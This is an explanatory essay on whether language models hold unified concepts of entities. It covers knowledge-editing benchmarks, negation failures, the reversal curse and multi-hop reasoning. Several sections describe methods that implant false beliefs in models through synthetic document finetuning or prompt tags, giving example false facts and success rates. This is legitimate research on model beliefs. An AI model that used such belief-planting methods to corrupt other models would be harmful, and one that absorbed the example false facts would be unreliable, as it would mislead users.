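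Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Believe It or Not*. One of their false claims, that gravity follows an inverse cube law, does not settle whether the length of a year on Earth would change. So for each false claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including some of its consequences, and tried to teach the model the whole description.

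The three accounts predict different results for the clear cases, as they do for a change of Cornell's president. After an edit that moves Cornell to Chicago, a model with separate facts would still place it in New York State, while a model with a concept of Cornell should change the state and time zone to match the city.

That last prediction is less certain than it looks, because a concept of Cornell could include both the city and the state without a change to one automatically changing the other. ROME also does nothing to update the state, because it searches only for a value that makes the model answer "Chicago". People keep outdated details too. Someone in New York who knows a friend has moved to Chicago may still phone an hour too early, but they notice the mistake when they think about it. A fair test should therefore also let the model reason before it answers.

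### Ripple effects and multi-step questions

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues called such consequences "ripple effects" and built a dataset, RippleEdits, to test whether an edited model's answers are consistent with the simple logical implications of the edit. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) quotes one of the dataset's edits, which makes Barnstable the birthplace of Harriet Tubman. If this is the town in Massachusetts, her birth state should change from Maryland to Massachusetts. It also becomes unclear whether she was born into slavery, since Massachusetts had ended slavery decades before her birth.

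Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE in the same year. Its questions take several steps to answer, such as "Who is the spouse of the U.S. President?" after an edit that changes the president. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that later research found that edited models often fail on such questions and that carefully worded prompts can bring back the old answer.

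Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, tried to generate questions about consequences automatically:

1. Find the entities mentioned in questions from two existing datasets, MLaKE and MQuAKE.
2. Download statements about those entities from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.
3. Run a program that looks for rules in the statements, such as "if two people are married, they have the same nationality".
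4. Have a language model use the rules and statements to write new questions with answers.
5. Edit a model and put the new questions to it.

They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one, up to a perfect score of 100. The table gives some of the results on MLaKE.

| Editing method | Model | F1, edited facts | F1, consequences |
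|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 medium | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| ROME | GPT-2 large | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Further training | GPT-2 large | 24.6 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 14.3 |

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues conclude that ROME and further training can insert a fact but not what follows from it. However, the edits themselves rarely worked, with no method getting more than 7.6% of the edited facts exactly right on either dataset. A model that doesn't give the new fact can't be expected to give its consequences.

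The result for knowledge neurons is also suspicious, because the model did much better on the consequences than on the edited facts. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generalises well. It seems more likely that many of the questions don't depend on the edits. One of their sample questions is where the astronomer Carl Sagan went to college, and the expected answer is Cornell. Sagan taught at Cornell, but he earned his degrees at the University of Chicago.

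Their main example has a different problem. They edit the model to say that the British actress Valerie Hobson is Australian, and then expect it to say that her husband is Australian too. But spouses often have different nationalities, so someone who learned that Hobson was Australian would have no reason to change their mind about her husband, John Profumo, a British government minister.

### Edited answers after "is not"

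Liu and colleagues used much simpler questions. In one example, an edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended. But it also tends to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

They tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. They also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. The table shows MEMIT's results in percent.

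| Model | Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Calls the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama | ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama | MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama | WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 60.9 |
| Qwen | Multi-CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen | ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen | MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 14.9 |
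| Qwen | WikiCounterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 13.6 |

The other methods mostly gave similar results. In Llama, for example, the new answer followed "is not" in 67% to 77% of cases on Multi-CounterFact, depending on the method.

The researchers also reversed the experiment by using "is not" in the edit. They used MEMIT to teach Llama to continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", and made similar edits for the other Multi-CounterFact facts. When the prompt used "is" instead, the model gave the edited answer 81.5% of the time.

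The results on WikiCounterfact don't show that Llama handled negation correctly, although they look like an exception. One of its edits makes the BBC Carl Sagan's employer, and after edits like this Llama rarely gave the new answer after "is not". That could be because such a sentence can continue in many other ways, such as "is not known". By a looser measure, which only compares the probabilities of the new answer and the old one, the new answer was still more likely after "is not" in 80.3% of cases.

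Liu and colleagues attribute these results to shortcuts. They compare editing to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon. The change exploits a quirk of the network and has nothing to do with gibbons. Editing methods also look for a small change that produces a chosen output, without requiring the model to use the new fact correctly elsewhere. The edit may therefore link "Darrieux" to "English" regardless of the words in between.

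This explanation fits the way the edits work. Later words can't affect the activations at the name, so the edited layer produces the same value for Darrieux whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The same is true of facts the model learned in training, so this alone isn't a fault. Later layers have to combine the "not" with what the model has retrieved about Darrieux. They could do this if the new value represented the fact that her native language is English, but not if it only made the word "English" more likely.

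The true-or-false results support the same conclusion, since an edit that only makes "English" more likely wouldn't help the model answer "true". But Liu and colleagues measured only how often the model accepted the new facts, not whether it also accepted statements that were still false. On MQuAKE, Qwen edited with the EMMET method produced the new answer in only 38.2% of cases, yet called 74.1% of the new facts true. The edits may just have made it more likely to answer "true".

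### Whether unedited models understand "not"

The negation results are evidence of a shortcut only if unedited models handle negation better with the facts they learned in training. If an unedited Llama continues "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", then the edit has replaced "French" with "English", and the model treats the new fact as it treated the old one. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happens, although it would have been easy to count.

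It probably happens fairly often. Quanta Magazine (2023) reported that some older specialist programs deleted "not" along with other common words before analysing a text. Language models keep the word, but the words that appear near "not" reveal less about its meaning than "flower" and "red" reveal about the meaning of "rose". In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues describe negation as a major bottleneck for models like BERT and test whether GPT-3 and other larger models have the same difficulty.

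More recent work suggests that models still had trouble with negation at the time of Liu and colleagues' experiments. In *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues called negation a substantial challenge for language models and built pairs of examples that differ only in negation, in four languages. Barreto and Jana, in *This is not a Disimprovement*, found that models often misinterpret negated statements. Better prompts raised accuracy on one type of question by up to 25%, so the original prompts caused some of the errors.

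None of these studies used Liu and colleagues' prompts, so they can't supply the missing figure, but they give reason to doubt that the editing methods caused all of the errors. Some of the 69.4% for Llama in the table is probably due to the model's ordinary trouble with "not", and the rest to the edit. Current models are much more capable than these two and may well handle such sentences easily, which would make them better subjects for the experiment.

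### Measuring how deeply a model believes a fact

Slocum and colleagues propose a broader test, which they call belief depth. It has three parts:

- Generality: the model uses the new fact in related tasks, even when nobody mentions it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when someone challenges it or tells it to examine its beliefs.
- Internal similarity: the model's activations for the new fact resemble those for facts it learned in ordinary training.

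One of their false facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, they had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on the fact only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. To test robustness, they used a second model to argue for four turns that the fact was false.

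Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods. The first was a prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on documents that another model has written as if the fact were true. For each fact, they used 40,000 such documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

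The prompted model used the new facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the others, much as the separate-facts account would predict. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because the method changes single statements, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each multi-paragraph description into separate edits.

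Training on documents worked much better. Models used most of the facts in related tasks and defended them in debate, sometimes arguing that the other model was wrong. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, the implanted beliefs persisted through up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, despite instructions to look for contradictions.

Document training was less reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. The less probable a false fact was to the original model, the harder it was to implant. This probability explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

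Slocum and colleagues first compared the activations by training a linear probe to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones. The probe classified most of the implanted facts as true, after both prompting and document training. Since the prompted models often stopped asserting the facts when challenged, this classification isn't strong evidence of belief.

In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes specifically to detect the false facts among these 40 and 20 others that they hadn't implanted. Each probe trained on 59 topics and classified the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training text ended and three of the five about plausible but false earlier events. Detecting a false fact this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves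 it, because the probes may have responded to quirks of the synthetic documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

Most of these facts are about general topics such as cakes and gravity, not entities in the sense used here, such as a particular person or country. The results are therefore better evidence of how models take in new information than of whether they have a concept of any one thing.

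A new location for Cornell University would probably be hard to implant, because so much text places the university in Ithaca. Moving Cornell College from Iowa to Chicago should be easier, but an edit that takes hold more fully would not show that the model has a better concept of the college. The university's location might be harder to change because the model's facts about the university fit together, so that a new location conflicts with the rest. But thousands of separate associations with Ithaca could produce the same difficulty.

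### A fact supplied in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger followed up on this work in November 2026. Document training requires a separate training run for every fact, so they tried to train one model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, then tested it on facts it had never seen.

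The main measure is how often the model acts on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences, the model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about the specific fact, except when the fact concerned an event after the end of the training text. It was less likely to keep to the fact when challenged. The method also worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which usually followed the fact but cited the prompt as its source.

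Some of the test facts came from other researchers' datasets, including RippleEdits. One was the false claim that Peking University dates from the eighteenth century (it opened in 1898). Before further training to stop it from citing the prompt, Qwen3-8B acted on about 55% of these outside facts without mentioning the prompt, compared with 78% of facts from Sutradhar and Roger's own collection.

They also found that ordinary document training can damage a model's ability to tell real entities from fictional ones, even when it implants a fact deeply. They gave models the names of 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts and the invented Ondari River, and measured how much more likely the models were to call the real ones real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost the ability to tell the two groups apart, while the model trained to believe facts in its prompt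 kept most of it.

### From a shallow edit to a missing concept

AlphaEdit's failures must be due at least partly to AlphaEdit itself, so they don't show that the model has only separate facts and no concepts. Slocum and colleagues applied both AlphaEdit and document training to Llama 3.3 70B. After document training, the model could use many of the new facts in code, estimates and arguments. It was therefore capable of using a fact in all these ways, even though it failed to do so when AlphaEdit inserted the same facts.

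Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that a model with edited weights may answer a question about "the president of the U.S." correctly but fail when the question refers to "the U.S. leader". Instead of editing the new facts into the weights, they trained a model on other facts to reason step by step from a fact in its prompt. Their system then looks up the relevant new fact and adds it to the prompt. It answered 89% of reworded questions correctly, even with 20,000 to 30,000 new facts to choose from.

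A model could therefore fail to update Cornell's state after a ROME edit and still work out "Illinois" from a sentence in its prompt. To do so, it would have to know that Chicago is in Illinois and apply that to Cornell. Such a model would have lacked a usable form of the new fact after the edit. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an essay in ICLR Blogposts, draws a related distinction between local rewrites, which change the answer to a small group of similar prompts, and wider changes to how facts relate.

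A shallow edit rules out one strong version of the entity-concept account, in which the model works out Cornell's state from its city every time someone asks. If it did, any edit that changed the city should also change the state. When the state stays the same, either the model has stored it separately or the edit hasn't changed the city that the rest of the model uses. Both are compatible with some kind of concept of Cornell.

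### From a deep edit to a concept

A deep edit is hard to interpret because the training documents probably state some of the new fact's consequences. Someone who used Slocum and colleagues' method to teach a model that Cornell is in Chicago would train it on 40,000 generated documents. Some would probably mention flights to O'Hare, grants from the state of Illinois or views of Lake Michigan. If the model then named O'Hare as Cornell's airport and Illinois as its state, it might have inferred both from the new location, or it might have learned each from the documents that mention it.

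Slocum and colleagues varied how many different instructions they used to generate the documents, while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. The models answered direct questions about the fact almost equally well in every case, but those trained on more varied documents were much better at using it in other contexts. Slocum and colleagues conclude that variety forces the model to integrate the fact with what it already knows. Variety could instead teach the model more separate associations, because varied documents cover more of the fact's consequences.

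*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), from Apollo Research, reports experience that supports the second explanation. The researchers' models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but didn't use it in tasks. For example, a model trained on documents about European regulators' preference for cautious programming might ignore that preference when rewriting a program. Training on documents about the same kind of programming task helped, which the researchers attribute to a stronger association between the fact and the task. They suggest that larger models may need such documents less.

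Sutradhar and Roger's results partly support the first explanation. Their model had seen no training documents about the test facts, so it had to work out the consequences itself. Given the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, for instance, it calculated that the company would be 28 years old in 2023. So even a fairly small model can draw such conclusions. But the fact was in the prompt, and a model may be worse at reasoning from a fact it has to retrieve from its weights.

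A better experiment would leave some consequences out of the documents. The documents could place Cornell in Chicago without mentioning airports, time zones or the state. If the model got all three right, the documents couldn't have supplied the answers directly. But a model with separate facts and no concept of Cornell could still answer by combining "Cornell is in Chicago" with a fact about Chicago, such as "Chicago is in Illinois". The experiment should therefore also ask about "the university that Ezra Cornell co-founded" and leave that description out of the documents.

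The same problem arises with facts that weren't implanted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that checking whether document training has worked requires essentially the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model holds a belief. Implanting a fact lets researchers control the training documents, but it doesn't give them a new way to tell a belief from a collection of associations.

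### Edits that carry over to paraphrases

The negation results weaken Budding's case for tacit knowledge, which relies on ROME edits carrying over to other wordings. The edits often carried over even to negated prompts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which mean the opposite. So an edit can carry over to paraphrases because they contain the same name and call for the same type of answer, whether or not the model has registered what they mean. The answers may still have a common cause, as Budding's argument requires, but it could be a link from "Darrieux" to "English" rather than knowledge of her native language.

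Slocum and colleagues trained some models only on paraphrases of a fact and others on varied documents. Both groups did about equally well on direct questions, but the models trained on paraphrases were much worse at using the fact elsewhere. Here too, correct answers to direct questions can't show how well a model has integrated a fact, even if the questions are worded in many ways.

The figure for unedited models is missing, but the argument fails whatever it is. If unedited models handle "not" properly with their own facts, edited facts behave differently from ordinary ones and are a poor guide to them. If they make the same mistake, a model can also pass a paraphrase test on an ordinary fact while ignoring the word that reverses the sentence's meaning.

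## Whether facts learned separately are joined

Researchers can test most cleanly whether a model joins facts learned from different texts or under different names by writing its training text themselves. They then know which facts the text contains and which words occur together, so they can ask a question that no sentence in the text answers.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. A program drew each person's university at random from 300 American institutions, so a model can't infer from the name "Anya Briar Forger" that she went to MIT. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts these biographies, ensures that no fact follows from any other, so a model can't reach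 an answer by reasoning.

The main experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small GPT-2 model from scratch on six-sentence biographies of all 100,000 people.
2. Train it further on questions and answers about half of them, such as which university Anya attended.
3. Ask the same questions about the other half. The model has read their biographies but has never seen a question about them.

When each person had one biography, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained for longer, did no better, but more varied biographies helped.

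| Biographies of each person | New questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used a probe to predict the first token of a person's university from the model's activations just after the person's name. When the model was trained on one biography per person, the probe was right 38.0% of the time, compared with 37.0% for always guessing the most common first token. Its accuracy reached 99.2% only after the text had also given the birth date and birth city. This suggests that the model had linked the university to the combination of name, birth date and birth city rather than to the name alone. When the model was trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe was right 100% of the time just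 after the name.

Training on well-documented people also helped the model learn about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy for people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text instead didn't have this effect. Text about other colleges might similarly help a model learn about Cornell College.

These results show when a model attaches facts to a name, but as with other probes, the facts could still be unconnected to each other. Anya also has only one full name, so the experiment can't test whether the model would recognise her under another.

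A model may also recall some facts from other facts instead of from the name. In one version of the text, the university always came just before the major. Probes predicted the major much better after the university had appeared, although the two were unrelated in the population.

### Finding a person from a university

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) asked the questions backwards in a companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*. About 333 of the invented people attended each university, so the university alone didn't identify anyone. The most detailed questions therefore gave all six attributes and asked only for the person's first name.

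A model that correctly answered where Anya studied still couldn't name her when given her university, major, employer and birthday. Accuracy on this task was close to zero, even with five varied training biographies per person. Using larger models or up to 50 times as many people made no difference. Accuracy improved only when the training biographies gave some of these attributes before the person's name first appeared.

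Repeating the full name in every sentence didn't help, even though this put some attributes before later mentions of the name. This is probably because the model could copy the name from the first sentence, so it never had to recall the name from the attributes during training.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same problem independently. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. They paired names and descriptions at random to avoid overlap with the model's earlier training text, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains. They asked the model about each fact in both directions.

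| Order in the training text | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested in the reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. Training it on other facts in both orders, as examples of reversal, didn't help. But models can easily reverse a fact that's in the prompt, so the difficulty is with facts stored in the weights.

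Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because most celebrities' parents have rarer names than the celebrities do.

The reversal curse is evidence against the simplest word-association account. If the association depended only on how often "Daphne Barrington" and "A Journey Through Time" occur together, the model should be able to produce either one from the other. The results fit better with associations that lead from earlier words to later ones, or with separate facts that the model can retrieve in only one direction.

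These results are a problem for the view that models have concepts of entities. Someone who has learned that Barrington directed the film can normally say who directed it. People do find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in humans as stark as the one in models.

### Why models fail in reverse

One explanation is that training never rewards the reverse prediction. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) sets out, a standard language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it:

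$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Here $x^i$ is the $i$-th of $L$ tokens and $x^{<i}$ is the tokens before it. For the sentence about Barrington, this product includes the probability of the film given her name, but not of her name given the film. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training therefore changes the representation of Barrington so that it leads to the film, without a corresponding change to that of the film.

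*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes a different explanation, that a model represents an entity differently as subject and as object. When the entity is the subject, the early layers assemble its representation from the tokens of its name. When the entity is the answer, the late layers represent it as they prepare to output its name. If the two representations don't match, a fact the model learned with Barrington as the answer won't be available when she's the subject.

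To test this, they first replaced each entity's name with a single vector of its own, which the model used both to read the entity and to give it as an answer. The training data included many facts in both directions, plus facts about other entities in one direction only. Ordinary transformers then reversed the one-way facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, so a perfect score is 1.

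Wang and Sun then gave each entity a name made of two tokens, like a first and last name, and accuracy in the reverse direction was 0.0%. Left-to-right training therefore can't be the whole explanation, because both versions used it. The model with names had to connect an entity in a question with the same entity in an answer, which the researchers had done for it in the first version.

They also blame overlap between names. Suppose that entities $a$ and $b$ produce activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in an MLP layer. One training step then changes the representation of $a$ by

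$$\Delta a = -\eta \|\alpha\|^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\, (\alpha^{\top}\beta) \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

$L$ is the model's error and $\eta$ is the step size. The first term is what the model should learn about $a$. The second comes from what it is learning about $b$, and it grows with the overlap $\alpha^{\top}\beta$. Learning about Cornell College could thus alter the model's representation of Cornell University, much as a ROME edit spreads to entities with similar keys.

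Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, offer some indirect support. They proved that, under their assumptions, training a one-layer transformer on facts stated in one direction leaves all the candidate names with equal scores when the question is asked in the other. They then added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text. These don't include whom Alice married, but they train the model to connect Alice in a question with Alice in an answer. The right name then gets the highest score in the one-layer model. In a real model with a billion weights, the method raised success on reverse questions from near zero to 50%.

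### Training methods that help

Earlier remedies mostly trained the model in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, without reversing the names. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, answered about 80% of the reverse questions correctly in one test, while Llama answered none correctly.

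In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested whether such training joins the two directions or teaches each one separately. They hid words in sentences and trained models to restore them. In a test with invented celebrities, BERT then answered 86.4% of the reverse questions and Google's Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0%. When they never hid the entity that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% in both models, which suggests that the models could recall an entity only if they had been trained to produce it.

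The activations for a fact and its reverse also remained far apart. In the model trained to predict the next token with masked examples, a linear probe given the difference between two facts' activations couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

This is better evidence about facts than about entities. The comparison used activations from just before the model answers, and the answer is Barrington in one case and her film in the other. Those activations might differ a lot even if the model used the same representation of Barrington both times.

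He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found the reversal curse even in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in words in any order and so train in both directions. They reduced it by making the training take account of whole entities and by using more balanced data.

Wang and Sun tried to connect the two representations directly by changing the model to predict the next entity's internal representation instead of the tokens of its name. The model could then reverse facts, but less well when it had more layers or when more entities shared parts of their names. Adding a memory layer that gives each name nearly separate storage improved the results considerably.

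These designs require researchers to tell the model where each entity appears in the text. The memory layer also requires each entity to have exactly one name, and Wang and Sun say that having several would hinder learning. This would be a serious problem for entities such as Cornell University, which people also call "Cornell".

### Identifying a city from distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that a model could combine information scattered across many training statements. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city, which gave only its distance or direction from known cities at least 2,000 km away. The distances included random errors of up to 200 km. None of the statements identified City 50337 as Paris or placed it in France.

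When the researchers asked which city a code stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. They also asked which food was common there, with wrong options from neighbouring countries. The model gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random choice among five. It wrote out no reasoning. The model didn't succeed when up to 200 of the statements were put in its prompt instead of the extra training, so it probably made the connection during training.

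This is hard to explain on the separate-facts account. The model had learned the distances under a code and the food under the name "Paris" or "France", and it used them together. Training may have improved the predicted distances most easily by linking the code to the model's existing representation of Paris. If so, the code became a new name for Paris, and the model could use it to retrieve facts it had learned under the old name.

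However, the model may have identified only the region. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul", even when the training text included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It also had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. A model that identified the country and then named its best-known city would get all five main test cities right, except perhaps New York, because the best-known American city is less obvious. The question about food also requires only the country.

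It would help to know whether a model's errors were consistent with each other, for example whether a model that mistook City 50337 for London also chose British food. Treutlein and colleagues report averages, which don't show this.

The training prompt also stated that each code stood for a real city, so the model didn't have to infer this. In other tasks, GPT-3.5 could often state a simple rule such as "add 14" after training only on examples of inputs and outputs, but it performed poorly on more complicated rules. GPT-4 did better overall.

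### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Researchers also ask two-step questions, such as "In which city is the university that Ezra Cornell co-founded?" They often make the model answer immediately, so that it has to do both steps internally.

A correct answer may still come from a shortcut, since "Ezra Cornell" and "Ithaca" often occur together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. For example, they warn that a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "United States" because she's American.

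*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to rule out such shortcuts. When both facts were invented, models couldn't combine them without writing out the intermediate step. But when Llama 3 8B learned an invented fact whose answer was an entity from its earlier training, it could sometimes combine that fact with what it had already learned about the entity. For example, a model taught that an invented person studied at Cornell might then be able to name the city they studied in.

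Recent models do much better with facts they already know. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age when he died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Few web pages are likely to connect Tesla with radon for this reason, so memorised answers probably can't explain the results.

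*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that models can learn to join separate facts without writing out the steps, but only from a lot of training data. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), every model answered at least 99.1% of one-step questions about birth years correctly. On the simplest two-step version, only transformers with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

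*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which models correctly retrieved the intermediate entity, but their higher layers often didn't use it. The order of the layers may explain this. If early layers add the facts about Cornell at the end of its name, a model that identifies Cornell as the subject of the question only in a late layer has already passed the layers that supply those facts. The model could therefore fail even if it has a good concept of Cornell.

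### Separate facts or one entity

The successes mostly involve entities that the models already knew well. GPT-3.5 connected a code to Paris, and Llama combined an invented fact with older knowledge. The failures on two-step questions with two invented facts may mean that a model needs a lot of text about an entity before it can connect new facts to it. If so, the entity-concept account could be right for Cornell University and the separate-facts account for a college that the model had barely read about. Another possible explanation is that facts learned in further training differ from facts learned in original training, whatever the entity.

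Neither explanation accounts for the reversal curse, since Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch on plenty of varied text about each person. The models could recall every attribute from a person's name, but not the name from the attributes. If they had one representation of Anya, they could reach it only from her name.

This affects whether a model can recognise an entity from a description. A model may know that Ezra Cornell co-founded Cornell University and still not recognise "the university that Ezra Cornell co-founded", unless its training text also stated the fact with the founder first. The training text surely did so for Cornell University, but for a less famous college, a model could name the founder when asked about the college and still be unable to name the college when asked about the founder.

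### Models that reason before answering

Current chatbots can write out reasoning before they answer, which makes many of these tasks much easier. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each college major an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked a model which of two people had the luckier major. Although the model had learned both people's majors, it was right only 53.9% of the time when it answered directly, slightly better than guessing. When it learned to write down both majors first, it was right 99.6% of the time.

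Written reasoning helps because it turns an intermediate result into text. Once a model has written "Cornell University", the name passes through all the layers, starting at the first, and the model can retrieve the university's location in the usual way. A failure to answer immediately may therefore show only that too few layers remained to retrieve the next fact.

Reasoning can also get around the reversal curse in some cases. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could similarly list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it reached Tom Cruise. The second method works only if the model is likely to list the right person, which would rarely happen with 100,000 equally obscure people.

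If a model still fails after it has had time to reason, that is stronger evidence that its facts about the entity aren't connected. But success after reasoning is weaker evidence for a concept than success without it, because the model could write down two separate facts, such as that Ezra Cornell co-founded Cornell University and that Cornell University is in Ithaca, and then combine them.

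## A combined test on universities

An edit can change an answer without showing how the model produced the original one. There is also a problem with probes, which can find information the model doesn't use. In *Slot Machines* (2026), for example, a model read a list of characters, including Alice and Bob, and their traits. Probes suggested that Alice's trait was readable at Bob's tokens, but changing the activations there had almost no effect on whether the model reported her trait.

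Some experiments both read a model's activations and change them. Researchers record the activations the model computes for one entity, substitute them for another entity's, and see which answers change. If the activations represent the entity, answers to many different questions should change together.

### Putting Tokyo in place of Paris

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test around such swaps. In one example, they give Llama-2-7B the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace some of the activations at the last token of "Paris" with those from a sentence about Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city". If the model answers "Asia", the replaced part carries the continent. They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", that part carries the continent separately from the language. The sentence about Tokyo contains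 no question, so the swap can't be copying an answer the model had already prepared there.

RAVEL has two measures for each attribute $A$. Cause is the share of questions about $A$ for which the answer changes to the donor's (here, Tokyo's). Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about other attributes for which the answer stays the same. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \frac{\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)}{2}$$

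The best method searched for a set of directions in the activations and copied only the components along them. For cities left out of the search, it changed the chosen attribute 57.1% of the time and preserved the others 89.8% of the time. It could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude.

Years were much harder to change. RAVEL also includes Nobel laureates, and none of the seven methods changed the birth year of a new laureate more than 2.3% of the time. Any experiment on founding years may run into the same difficulty.

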